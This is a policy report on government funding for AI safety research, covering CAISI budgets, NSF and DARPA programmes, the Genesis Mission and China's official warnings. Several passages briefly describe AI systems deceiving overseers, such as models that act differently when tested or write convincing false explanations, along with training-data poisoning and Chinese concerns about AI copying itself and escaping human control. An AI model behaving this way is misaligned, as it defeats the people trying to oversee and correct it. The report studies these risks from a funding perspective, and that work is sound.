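On 29 September 2026, Trump met the leaders of large AI companies at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that government agencies have to use the new term and that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI changed its name in October as a result of this policy.

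The other document was a voluntary accord with the companies. Its signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company would set up strong internal controls, bring in an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord also covers protection against AI systems entering computers without authorisation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

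Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the accord would be "morally binding". He planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. Amodei was more cautious, saying that "the technology has very real risks". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

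The companies are responsible for taking the steps, none of which involves a federal research grant. An auditor that a company can replace the following year has a conflict of interest, which a well-funded public centre could offset by repeating some of the tests. The accord leaves room for such a role later by stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

### What $10 million buys

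For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress refused, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* puts NIST's total at $1.847 billion. This was about 27% more than the year before, though part of the money was for buildings.

CAISI did not share in the increase. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions that Congress attached to the law. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. NIST could therefore spend $6 million through CAISI and still follow the instructions, so long as it spent the other $49 million on AI elsewhere in the agency.

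The $10 million is a little over half a percent of NIST's budget. The rest of the AI money may pay for some safety research too, since NIST's laboratories work on measuring the reliability of AI systems, but Congress did not specify how much.

To estimate roughly how large a centre each budget could support, suppose a technical employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space. Suppose also that half of the budget goes on staff and the other half on computing, outside experts and secure facilities.

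| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Most that CAISI could receive for fiscal 2026 | 17 |
| $20 million | House bill of June 2026 | 33 |
| About $80 million | Britain's planned budget for AISI, £60 million | 133 |
| $100 million | Amendment to the House bill, later withdrawn | 167 |

The real numbers depend on salaries, how much computing the companies provide, and how many staff are borrowed from other agencies. Still, seventeen people would struggle to test every major American model for cyber, biological and chemical risks while also studying Chinese models and writing standards, and would have little time left for research on better tests.

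### The bill for $20 million and the amendment for $100 million

Members of both parties tried to give CAISI a firmer basis in 2026. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill on AI standards and evaluation on 26 February with three co-sponsors, two of them Democrats (U.S. Senate (2026)). In April, members of the House asked the leaders of its appropriations committee to fund NIST's AI work fully, including interpretability and testing. Their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), presented this as a way to keep the country's lead in AI. But the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would have cut funding for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, by 12.4% (James (2026), *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations*).

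On 25 June the House Science Committee considered a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law. The chairman, Brian Babin, told members that AI seemed to dominate every newspaper, news channel and podcast (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 but put off the question of funding.

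The text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. For that the centre would have to:

- test American and foreign models for risks to national and economic security;
- look for ways to stop people stealing models or getting round their safeguards;
- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, including on robustness and interpretability;
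- compare the abilities of American models with those of rivals such as China;
- define which AI systems its work should cover, and update the definition.

According to the House Science Committee, members adopted amendments during the meeting that added tasks on standards for AI agents, interpretability research, and tracking how far AI can do AI research by itself. All three are relevant to safety, but the $20 million stayed the same.

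Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, but then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, and that the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for a vote of the whole House. Babin also wanted more than $20 million but worried that settling the number too early could make the bill harder to pass. He promised to work with the sponsors on it.

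Uncertainty about the exact amount is a weak reason to choose $20 million, since Obernolte and Babin both expected that number to be too low. An authorisation binds nobody, so a figure that turned out to be too high could have done little harm. There is still a case for waiting, because a law that named $100 million could attract opposition from members who would accept a small centre, and the centre might have trouble spending ten times its previous maximum in one year.

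The bill would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice-president's salary. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment as well, saying the right number was unclear. Even at $300,000 each, probably more than the bill would allow, 15 experts would cost $4.5 million a year, so the centre would reach the hiring limit well before their pay used up $20 million.

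The centre would need a company's agreement to publish information the company had shared with it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company. These limits might make developers more willing to cooperate. But if the centre found a serious flaw, its staff might be unable to warn the public in any detail.

The centre's legal basis would also be temporary, because the bill's provisions expire five years after it becomes law. If it became law in spring 2027, they would lapse in spring 2032, about halfway through fiscal 2032, the last year of authorised funding. The bill would at least require the Commerce Department to report the centre's budget to Congress every year, which would make it easier to see how much NIST actually spends.

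### The unfinished budget for 2027

CAISI's funding still depends on the yearly appropriations law, which Congress has not passed. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its version for fiscal 2027 to the full House on 15 May. The Senate committee's draft dates from 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and other agencies to make the country more competitive. For 2026, Congress put its instructions on CAISI in an explanatory statement too. A passage in a committee's statement is only a negotiating position, because the House and Senate can still change an amount, turn a minimum into a maximum or drop an item before they agree on a final law.

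A stopgap law is funding the agencies until 11 December, and Congress had not settled the amounts or conditions by 19 November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If CAISI can spend at last year's maximum rate, it has about $2 million for the ten weeks the stopgap covers. It can't safely offer permanent jobs to a large new team on that basis.

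The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, found that the Senate's bills keep funding for most civilian research close to its 2026 level, while the administration wanted deep cuts at nearly every agency. A flat budget is therefore more likely for NIST than a collapse or a large increase, though this does not determine CAISI's share. Members of Congress also worry that agencies are delaying, redirecting or failing to spend money that Congress has already provided. CAISI is vulnerable to this because officials can easily follow an instruction to spend "up to" a sum without spending it all.

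### Pacing AI, and the case against it

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Measurements like those Anthropic has proposed could be a starting point.

Developing these tools would be safety research, and some of it suits CAISI. The House committee had already voted to have the centre track progress towards AI that does AI research. The economic case for public funding also applies, since a company that did this work would have little to sell. The September accord instead dealt with how companies check their own systems, and it did not commit the government to the effort the employees wanted.

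The administration's main argument against regulation is that the United States leads in AI because it has refused to burden its companies. In the June order, Trump credited the country's success to its talent and to his refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He also argued that the country is safer when it can quickly use the best technology against its enemies. At the September meeting, he praised the companies for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

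Officials also suspect that large companies want rules that would hurt smaller competitors. In November, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan for compulsory outside tests and waiting periods "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could afford compulsory tests with a high fixed cost more easily than a new company could. A government could reduce this advantage by testing only the most capable models or by paying for the tests itself.

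These arguments are about rules and do little to justify a small testing budget. If the government will not require developers to prove that their models are safe, it depends more on voluntary tests, and good tests need staff and computing. A centre with no power to regulate, like the one in Obernolte's bill, would fit the administration's approach. The most sensitive tests use classified information that a private auditor may not be allowed to see, which weakens any objection that companies should pay for the work.

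### What the elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

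The effect on CAISI's funding depends partly on timing. If the current Congress passes a full budget in December, Republicans will largely have written the terms of the 2027 budget. If it passes another stopgap that runs into the new year, Democrats will have more say over that budget. Either way, Democrats will lead the work on the fiscal 2028 budget. Obernolte's bill will expire if it has not become law by 3 January, when the current Congress ends, and someone would have to reintroduce it.

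The main obstacles in 2026 were the lack of an agreed sum and of time on the House floor, rather than party control. Every member of the Science Committee who voted on the bill supported it, and the committee's Republican chairman wanted a higher figure. The new majority could agree on a sum and schedule a vote, but it could also pass a law that gives CAISI more models to test without giving it more money. An increase that Trump opposed would also be harder to carry out, because his officials would be spending the money.

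### Did the statements lead to money?

Congress set aside the first $10 million four months after Biden's order and Harris's announcement, and the money was for the institute Harris had announced. This links their statements to the funding fairly directly, although Congress might have paid NIST to test AI anyway after the release of ChatGPT. The link between the Trump administration's statements and funding is much weaker. The Senate bill and the House members' letter both came before the order of 2 June, so the order cannot have started the push for a larger budget.

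No statement by either president or vice-president included a sum for the centre. Biden's administration named one in its March 2024 budget request, more than four months after the order. The request gave Congress a specific figure to accept or refuse, and Congress provided no comparable increase. The later orders and accord set deadlines and procedures, so an official could comply with all of them without spending more on safety research.

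The first $10 million was new to the institute, though NIST as a whole had less to spend that year. The 2026 money continued the programme but was no higher, so it was worth less after two years of inflation. The proposed $20 million would be about twice that, but so far it is only an authorisation in a bill that has passed one committee.

The centre has outlasted the Biden administration, and the Trump administration uses it despite being hostile to the phrase "AI safety". It survived, as Britain's AISI did, by concentrating on national security, where both parties wanted tests. Unlike AISI, it has no budget for future years, and until Congress establishes it in law, a commerce secretary can close it.

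## The United States: research grants for AI safety

CAISI tests models with its own staff. The federal government funds outside researchers mainly through the NSF and DARPA, the military research agency. The NSF's one grant competition for AI safety offered $10 million a year, about as much as CAISI gets. In July 2026, federal agencies pledged more than $5 billion to the use of AI in other sciences.

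### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF opened its competition in February 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for about nine projects a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but their teams had to test their ideas on a real system.

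Michael Littman of the NSF told Federal News Network that the aim was software that stays safe as it adapts to new data, and the programme borrowed from how engineers build bridges and aircraft. Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and propose a way to measure it. For a warehouse robot, a team might promise fewer than one collision with a person in ten million hours, as long as the lights are on and no more than ten people are on the floor. The team would have to support that number with mathematics, simulation or a prototype.

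The programme covered several branches of AI safety research. The NSF's list of failures included systems that competently pursue an objective nobody intended, the central concern of alignment research. The NSF also invited interpretability work, for cases where testing a model from the outside would miss unexpected behaviour.

The NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate. A year later, Ren and colleagues documented the problem this rule guards against, finding that some safety scores mostly track general capability. The NSF also excluded defences against deliberate attackers, so a team studying how people trick chatbots into giving weapon instructions had to seek other funding.

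An NSF programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts read each proposal. They judged what it would add to knowledge and how it would benefit society, which are the criteria for every NSF grant. They also scored the safety plan and the plan for validating it.

The NSF announced the first awards, totaling $10.9 million, on 31 October 2023. According to ExecutiveGov, the money went to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Several were about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A second round closed in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

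The safety competition was small by the NSF's standards. The agency spends over $700 million a year on AI, according to *Super Intelligence*, a web page it renamed to comply with Trump's September order. The competition's $10 million a year is about 1.4% of that. The NSF also funds related work, including with part of the $140 million it invested in seven AI institutes in 2023. Those institutes study trustworthy AI alongside subjects such as climate change, education and the brain.

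### A charity's share of a public programme

Private philanthropy provided part of the $20 million. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, was its partner.

The NSF kept control of the awards. The charities could observe the review, read the reviewers' anonymized comments, and see the winners' reports. The charities' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid.

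The arrangement let the charities support $20 million of research for $5 million. An NSF grant is also prestigious in universities, so it may have attracted professors who would not have applied to a charity concerned with AI catastrophe. But the charities gave up any say over which projects won. Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, while the NSF also welcomed projects on medical systems and self-driving vehicles. A better safety guarantee for a hospital monitor, for example, would be useful but might do little to reduce the risks that motivated the donors.

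It is unclear whether the NSF would have run the competition without the donation. If so, the charities saved taxpayers $5 million. If not, their offer moved about $15 million of public money towards safety, probably from other computing research. Governments that want to start a safety programme cheaply could copy this arrangement, and the British Alignment Project has since done something similar with money from companies. Charities bring less of a conflict of interest than companies because the researchers are not studying the donors' products.

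### DARPA's earlier programmes

DARPA had been paying for interpretability and robustness research since the late 2010s. Its programme on AI that explains its decisions ended in 2021, and its former manager, David Gunning, and colleagues reviewed the results that year. People preferred systems that gave explanations, and the explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse, so an explanation that satisfies users may not help them catch mistakes.

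Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, studied attacks such as printed patches that make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Its researchers produced free software for testing defences, and DARPA passed the tools to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. A successor, SABER, is meant to give the military a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find weaknesses.

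These programmes served military users, but much of the research was public and other scientists could build on it.

### What the senators asked for in 2024

On 15 May 2024, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy after a year of closed meetings with experts. The Computing Research Association (2024), which represents university computer scientists, observed that the senators gave research more attention in the roadmap than any other subject.

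The Senate AI Working Group's first recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. The senators took the figure from a national security commission, which in 2021 had set it as a goal for 2026, according to Michigan Public (2024). They also wanted emergency appropriations to close the gap with existing spending, starting with a research effort across several departments. Civilian agencies had spent about $1.7 billion on AI research in 2022, so the target was almost 19 times that amount.

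The senators listed explainability and security among the topics that the research effort should cover, and they wanted money for testing facilities at NIST. According to a news article on techyes, they asked for a framework to decide when a safety test should be required, rather than compulsory tests for all new models. They gave no separate sum for any of this, so Congress and the agencies could have met the $32 billion target without spending anything on safety.

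The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the roadmap contained few explicit guardrails. A coalition of advocacy groups published a "shadow report" that accused the senators of putting the industry's interests ahead of the public's.

Congress passed no emergency appropriation for AI that year. It also did not pass the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers a permanent national computing service. The senators had endorsed the bill, according to MeriTalk.

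### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration published in July, is mostly about building AI faster, with fewer rules and more data centres. But one passage addresses the safety problem that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. The administration wanted to solve this because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

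The passage made three recommendations:

- DARPA should lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, working with CAISI and the NSF.
- The next national plan for AI research, a successor to the one from 2016, should give priority to the same topics.
- Agencies should hold "AI hackathons", which Breaking Defense describes as open invitations to outside experts to look for flaws in AI systems.

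The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, read this as a call for "major investment", but the administration did not specify an amount. Joe O'Brien, who led the survey of research priorities described earlier, welcomed the programme in comments published by the think tank IAPS. He hoped it would also cover topics that companies neglect, such as what happens when many AI agents interact.

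DARPA carried out the first recommendation under the name AI Forge. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists the 15 research problems that resulted from the workshop, five for each topic.

One interpretability problem is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision, not just features that tend to accompany it. Suppose a model that sorts satellite images labels a truck as a missile launcher, and its activity is high wherever the image shows a shadow. Researchers could suppress the activity linked to shadows and see whether the label changes. If it does not, the shadow was a coincidence, and an analyst who blamed it would have misunderstood the error.

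DARPA also warns that a system for explaining models automatically could produce fluent but false explanations. The control problems include keeping an agent within set permissions and designing tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Under robustness, DARPA asks researchers to look for ways to limit the damage from a few malicious files hidden in a huge training set. Another problem is how groups of agents can keep cooperating after an attacker takes over one of them, which is close to what O'Brien had requested.

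DARPA justifies public funding with a military version of the market-failure argument, which is that companies underfund these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. The agency hopes early results will persuade companies to invest in the same topics, an effect known as crowding in. But a reliable way to control AI agents would also be very valuable to the companies that sell them, so some projects may duplicate work those companies are doing in private.

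Nearly 130 universities responded when DARPA asked who was interested (DARPA's *AI Forge*). GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's website, explains how they compete:

1. Each university may enter one five-page summary per round, on one research problem.
2. A governing council chooses some of the teams to present their projects at a "pitch day".
3. The council picks the winners, and the nonprofit Riverside Research negotiates their contracts.
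4. The winners have 12 months to produce results, and they normally release their work under an open-source licence.

The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, not counting computing. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, by the consulting firm EverGlade, reported that DARPA expected projects to cost from about $750,000 to $3 million or more. Rounds are due about every six months. If each produced ten projects at the first round's cap, the programme would cost $30 million a year, three times as much as the NSF competition. This figure is only an illustration, because DARPA has not fixed the number of awards. The programme's website lists 129 institutions but no active projects.

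One-year projects reduce the risk that a model will be obsolete before the research on it ends, but they are a poor way to train doctoral students, who need four or five years of support. Foreign researchers can take part but cannot lead a project unless they are permanent residents, which prevents some people working in American laboratories from leading one.

The LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. But as with the office assistant described earlier, fixing the failures that officers notice could lead the military to rely on AI in more dangerous settings.

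### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House put the Department of Energy in charge because the department's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and large collections of scientific data.

At a summit on 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in commitments for the Genesis Mission from over 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The same day, the Energy Department named the first 278 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications.

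The 278 projects came from one Energy Department call with about $293 million available, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. That is roughly 6% of the $5 billion, which some news reports wrongly treated as the projects' budget. The rest consists of separate pledges by other agencies. The NSF promised $380 million for 20 automated laboratories with the Astera Institute, a private research foundation, as GovConWire reports. The defence department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Congress has not yet passed the 2027 budget.

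The Energy Department moved quickly, opening the call in March, four months after Trump's order, and choosing the projects in July. AI Forge was slower, taking six months just to get from the Action Plan to DARPA's workshop.

### Research with AI and research on AI safety

Genesis projects typically use AI as a research tool. A team led by the University of Florida is building an AI system that combines electron microscopy with computer models to find stronger, more heat-resistant materials (University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team* (2026)). Another team, led by the University of Southern California, is developing AI to predict turbulence (Brooks's *Genesis Mission* (2026)). The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for designing and building nuclear reactors faster (Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026)).

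AI safety researchers study the AI system itself. The turbulence team, by contrast, will succeed if its model's predictions match the air flow over a real wing. The team does not need to know whether the model would behave differently when nobody was checking, or how someone might misuse it. Even a perfect result would teach other developers little about making their systems safe.

The two kinds of research overlap when scientists can no longer check the AI's work. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 new alloys and explains why each should resist heat. A laboratory can test perhaps 50, so the scientists must decide which explanations to believe. If the system has learned to write convincing explanations for poor alloys, the scientists will struggle to pick out the good ones. One of the AI Forge problems is how to evaluate scientific AI after it surpasses human experts. A solution would also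 help people oversee AI in other fields.

Automated laboratories are a second overlap. An AI system that orders chemicals and runs equipment needs limits on what it can do, and researchers could use such a laboratory to test whether those limits work. A third is AI that controls important machinery. The Energy Department is paying the University of Arkansas to protect AI that detects faults on the power grid (University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026)). This is safety research on a specialised system, whether or not the Genesis Mission funds it.

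One percent of the $5 billion would be $50 million, two and a half times what the NSF planned to spend on its whole safety competition. The Genesis Mission could fund safety research without changing its main purpose.

### Computing for universities

A university team that wants to study a large model needs money for computing as well as salaries. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter uses two bytes. A team would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load it. Interpretability researchers then have to run it many thousands of times while recording its internal activity.

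The National AI Research Resource is the government's attempt to share computing with researchers who cannot afford it. The January 2021 law that set up the national AI initiative required a study of the idea, and the NSF launched a pilot in 2024, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Agencies and companies contributed computing time, data and access to models. The pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

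In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (UC San Diego Today, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The centre will run a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. The award pays mainly for staff and services rather than new chips. A related award of $24.5 million, for a platform that shares scientific data, brings the total to nearly $60 million (Hoke, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, 2026).

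Safety researchers need access to models as well as more computing. They can run a model on publicly funded computers only if its developer has released the parameters. Credits for a closed model let them ask it questions but usually not see its internal activity. AI Forge promises universities both computing and access to advanced models, but its first round provides these through the cloud, and how much a team can inspect will depend on the companies.

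### The administration's priorities and the critics

The table compares the rough scale of the American programmes. The sums cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the programmes by annual budget.

| Programme | Money | Is it AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned over two years, a quarter of it from charity | Yes |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Yes, for national security |
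| National AI Research Resource operations centre | $35 million over five years | Only when its users study safety |
| First Genesis Mission projects | About $293 million | Mostly not |
| All Genesis Mission pledges | More than $5 billion over several years | Mostly not |

The administration argues that AI can make all of science more productive. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) states the goal of doubling the country's scientific productivity. Kratsios's office also published a report at the July summit on how the United States can stay ahead of China in AI (Skinner, 2026). The report recommends shifting research money away from universities and towards individual scientists, as well as data and laboratories that AI can use (The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

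Faster research on medicines and energy could do enormous good, and a government is entitled to spend more on that than on safety. But the administration also proposed deep cuts to other research for 2027, which makes its priorities harder to defend. AI systems for science learn from experiments that other grants paid for, and the people who check the systems' results train in university laboratories.

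Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects in the first Genesis awards, so the awards shift less funding away from universities than the report recommends. But they do shift funding towards AI. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes the $5 billion as part of an effort to reshape federal science spending, which suggests that much of it would otherwise have gone to different research.

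The administration's case for speed also strengthens the case for safety research. If AI makes scientists twice as productive, it will do the same for people developing more capable AI and for anyone trying to make a weapon. The Action Plan reflects part of this argument, since it treats reliability as a condition for using AI in defence. It gives much less attention to failures that would harm the public without interfering with a military mission.

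### Did the statements lead to grants?

The NSF opened its competition eight months before Biden signed his executive order, so the competition cannot be a result of the order, although the agency announced the first awards the day after he signed. The Senate roadmap came later, and Congress did not adopt the roadmap's spending target.

AI Forge is more clearly linked to a leader's statement than any other American safety programme. The Action Plan named DARPA as the lead agency, CAISI and the NSF as its partners, and three research topics. DARPA followed all of this and quotes the recommendation in its report. It had worked on two of the topics for years and might have continued without the plan, but a joint programme with CAISI and the NSF would have been less likely.

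The senators named a sum for AI as a whole, but the administration did not say how much AI Forge should receive, so there is no way to tell whether DARPA is spending as much as the White House intended. DARPA has more than $4 billion a year and can fund a programme of this size by spending less elsewhere, so AI Forge may involve no new money. The $5 million from charity is the only money in these safety programmes that clearly came from outside the existing federal budget.

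The NSF competition ended after two rounds, while Biden was still in office. The National AI Research Resource has lasted longer. It began as a pilot under Biden and received five years of funding for its operations centre under Trump, perhaps because scientists in every field want computing time and both parties can support it without describing it as safety research.

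## China: warnings from the top and funding that is hard to see

Chinese officials have written about the danger of losing control of AI since 2024, and by November 2026 the Communist Party's leading theory journal was discussing a threat to human survival. None of the main statements included a sum for safety research. China has no public budget line like those of the British and American institutes, so outsiders must infer the funding from papers, lists of laboratories and grant notices.

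### The statements, April 2025 to November 2026

On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party general secretary, led a session on AI for the Politburo, about two dozen senior leaders. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities, according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He called for laws, standards and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. But he spent much of the session on building AI, and the research centre CSET notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) that he stressed superiority in AI and the need for better Chinese chips and software.

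Chinese regulators raised the risk of losing control of AI before Xi did. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the concern to a September 2024 safety framework written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence, and the newest version warns that AI may start to accelerate its own progress, as Thorbecke notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

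On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Zhou (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, a Chinese news report, gives Wang's answer at length. He listed four tasks for the years to 2030:

- write laws and standards, and revise them as the technology changes;
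- adapt supervision, for example by letting companies try out products in a controlled setting;
- divide responsibility between government, industry, companies and the public;
- deal with the effects on jobs, individual rights and mental health.

He wanted developers to report incidents and software flaws, but none of the four tasks was to fund research. At the same event, another official forecast that the output of emerging "pillar" industries would double to more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by the end of the decade.

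The starkest warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party journal, which published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival.

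This warning is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gave far more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations and export controls. The closest thing to a funding request is a call to speed up the development and open sharing of "governance technologies", such as trustworthy AI, risk detection and tools for spotting deepfakes.

| Date | Statement | Request closest to safety research | Sum for safety |
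|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None |
| July 2026 | Xi at the Shanghai conference | The same systems, and human control of AI | None |
| 3 November 2026 | Planning agency's press conference | Safety standards for the whole life cycle | None |
| 16 November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | Faster development of governance technologies | None |

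### How much authority each text carries

Xi's remarks to the Politburo carry the most weight. The think tank CSIS explains in the introduction to its translation of *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调* that the topics of Politburo study sessions can show what the party's leaders consider most important. The state news agency publishes a summary, which officials in ministries, provinces, universities and state companies study and cite in their own plans. Ignoring it would be risky for an official, but the summary rarely specifies who should do what, so an official can respond by writing a standard as easily as by funding a laboratory.

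In the following months, China responded on safety mostly with rules. A standards body released guidelines for AI emergencies, one of the things Xi had asked for, but they mention the risks of frontier models only briefly. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported both.

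The planning agency drafts the five-year plans and approves large investment projects, so its promises are usually backed by some administrative work. But Wang is the deputy head of one of its departments, and an answer at a press conference has no legal force. Other agencies still have to write the standards. China had no national AI law when he spoke, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

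The consultancy Trivium China (2026) calls *Qiushi* the party's top theory journal. Officials read it to learn how the leadership wants them to understand a subject, but an essay there does not instruct any ministry to spend money. Readers can take an article more seriously when a minister signs it, as the state security minister, Chen Yixin, did in April 2026 with one on threats to China.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said the November essay contained the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post that reports Sheehan's view, adds that some may see the essay as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

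### Where the public money could be

The easiest funding figures to find are those of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the counterpart of the American NSF. One of its programmes funds AI methods that are both explainable and general. Its calls have offered about 800,000 yuan ($110,000) over three years for small projects and about 3 million yuan ($420,000) over four years for larger ones. Only part of this money counts as safety funding, because explaining a model's decisions is interpretability research but making AI methods more general is capability research. The grants also don't cover most of professors' salaries, which universities pay.

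State laboratories do much of the more specialised work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, test AI systems for risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence brings together many of the capital's researchers. In 2026 the separate Beijing AI Safety Institute produced a tool to find security problems in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, according to *AI Safety in China*.

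None of these bodies has a published safety budget. The Shanghai laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be hard to tell from even its total budget how much it spends on safety.

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association abroad as its equivalent of the British and American institutes. The association became public shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, after other countries had formed their network of institutes without China (DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025)). Its official address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its members include the laboratories above. Its Chinese name uses the word "network", which is more accurate than "association". Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described it in early 2025 as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

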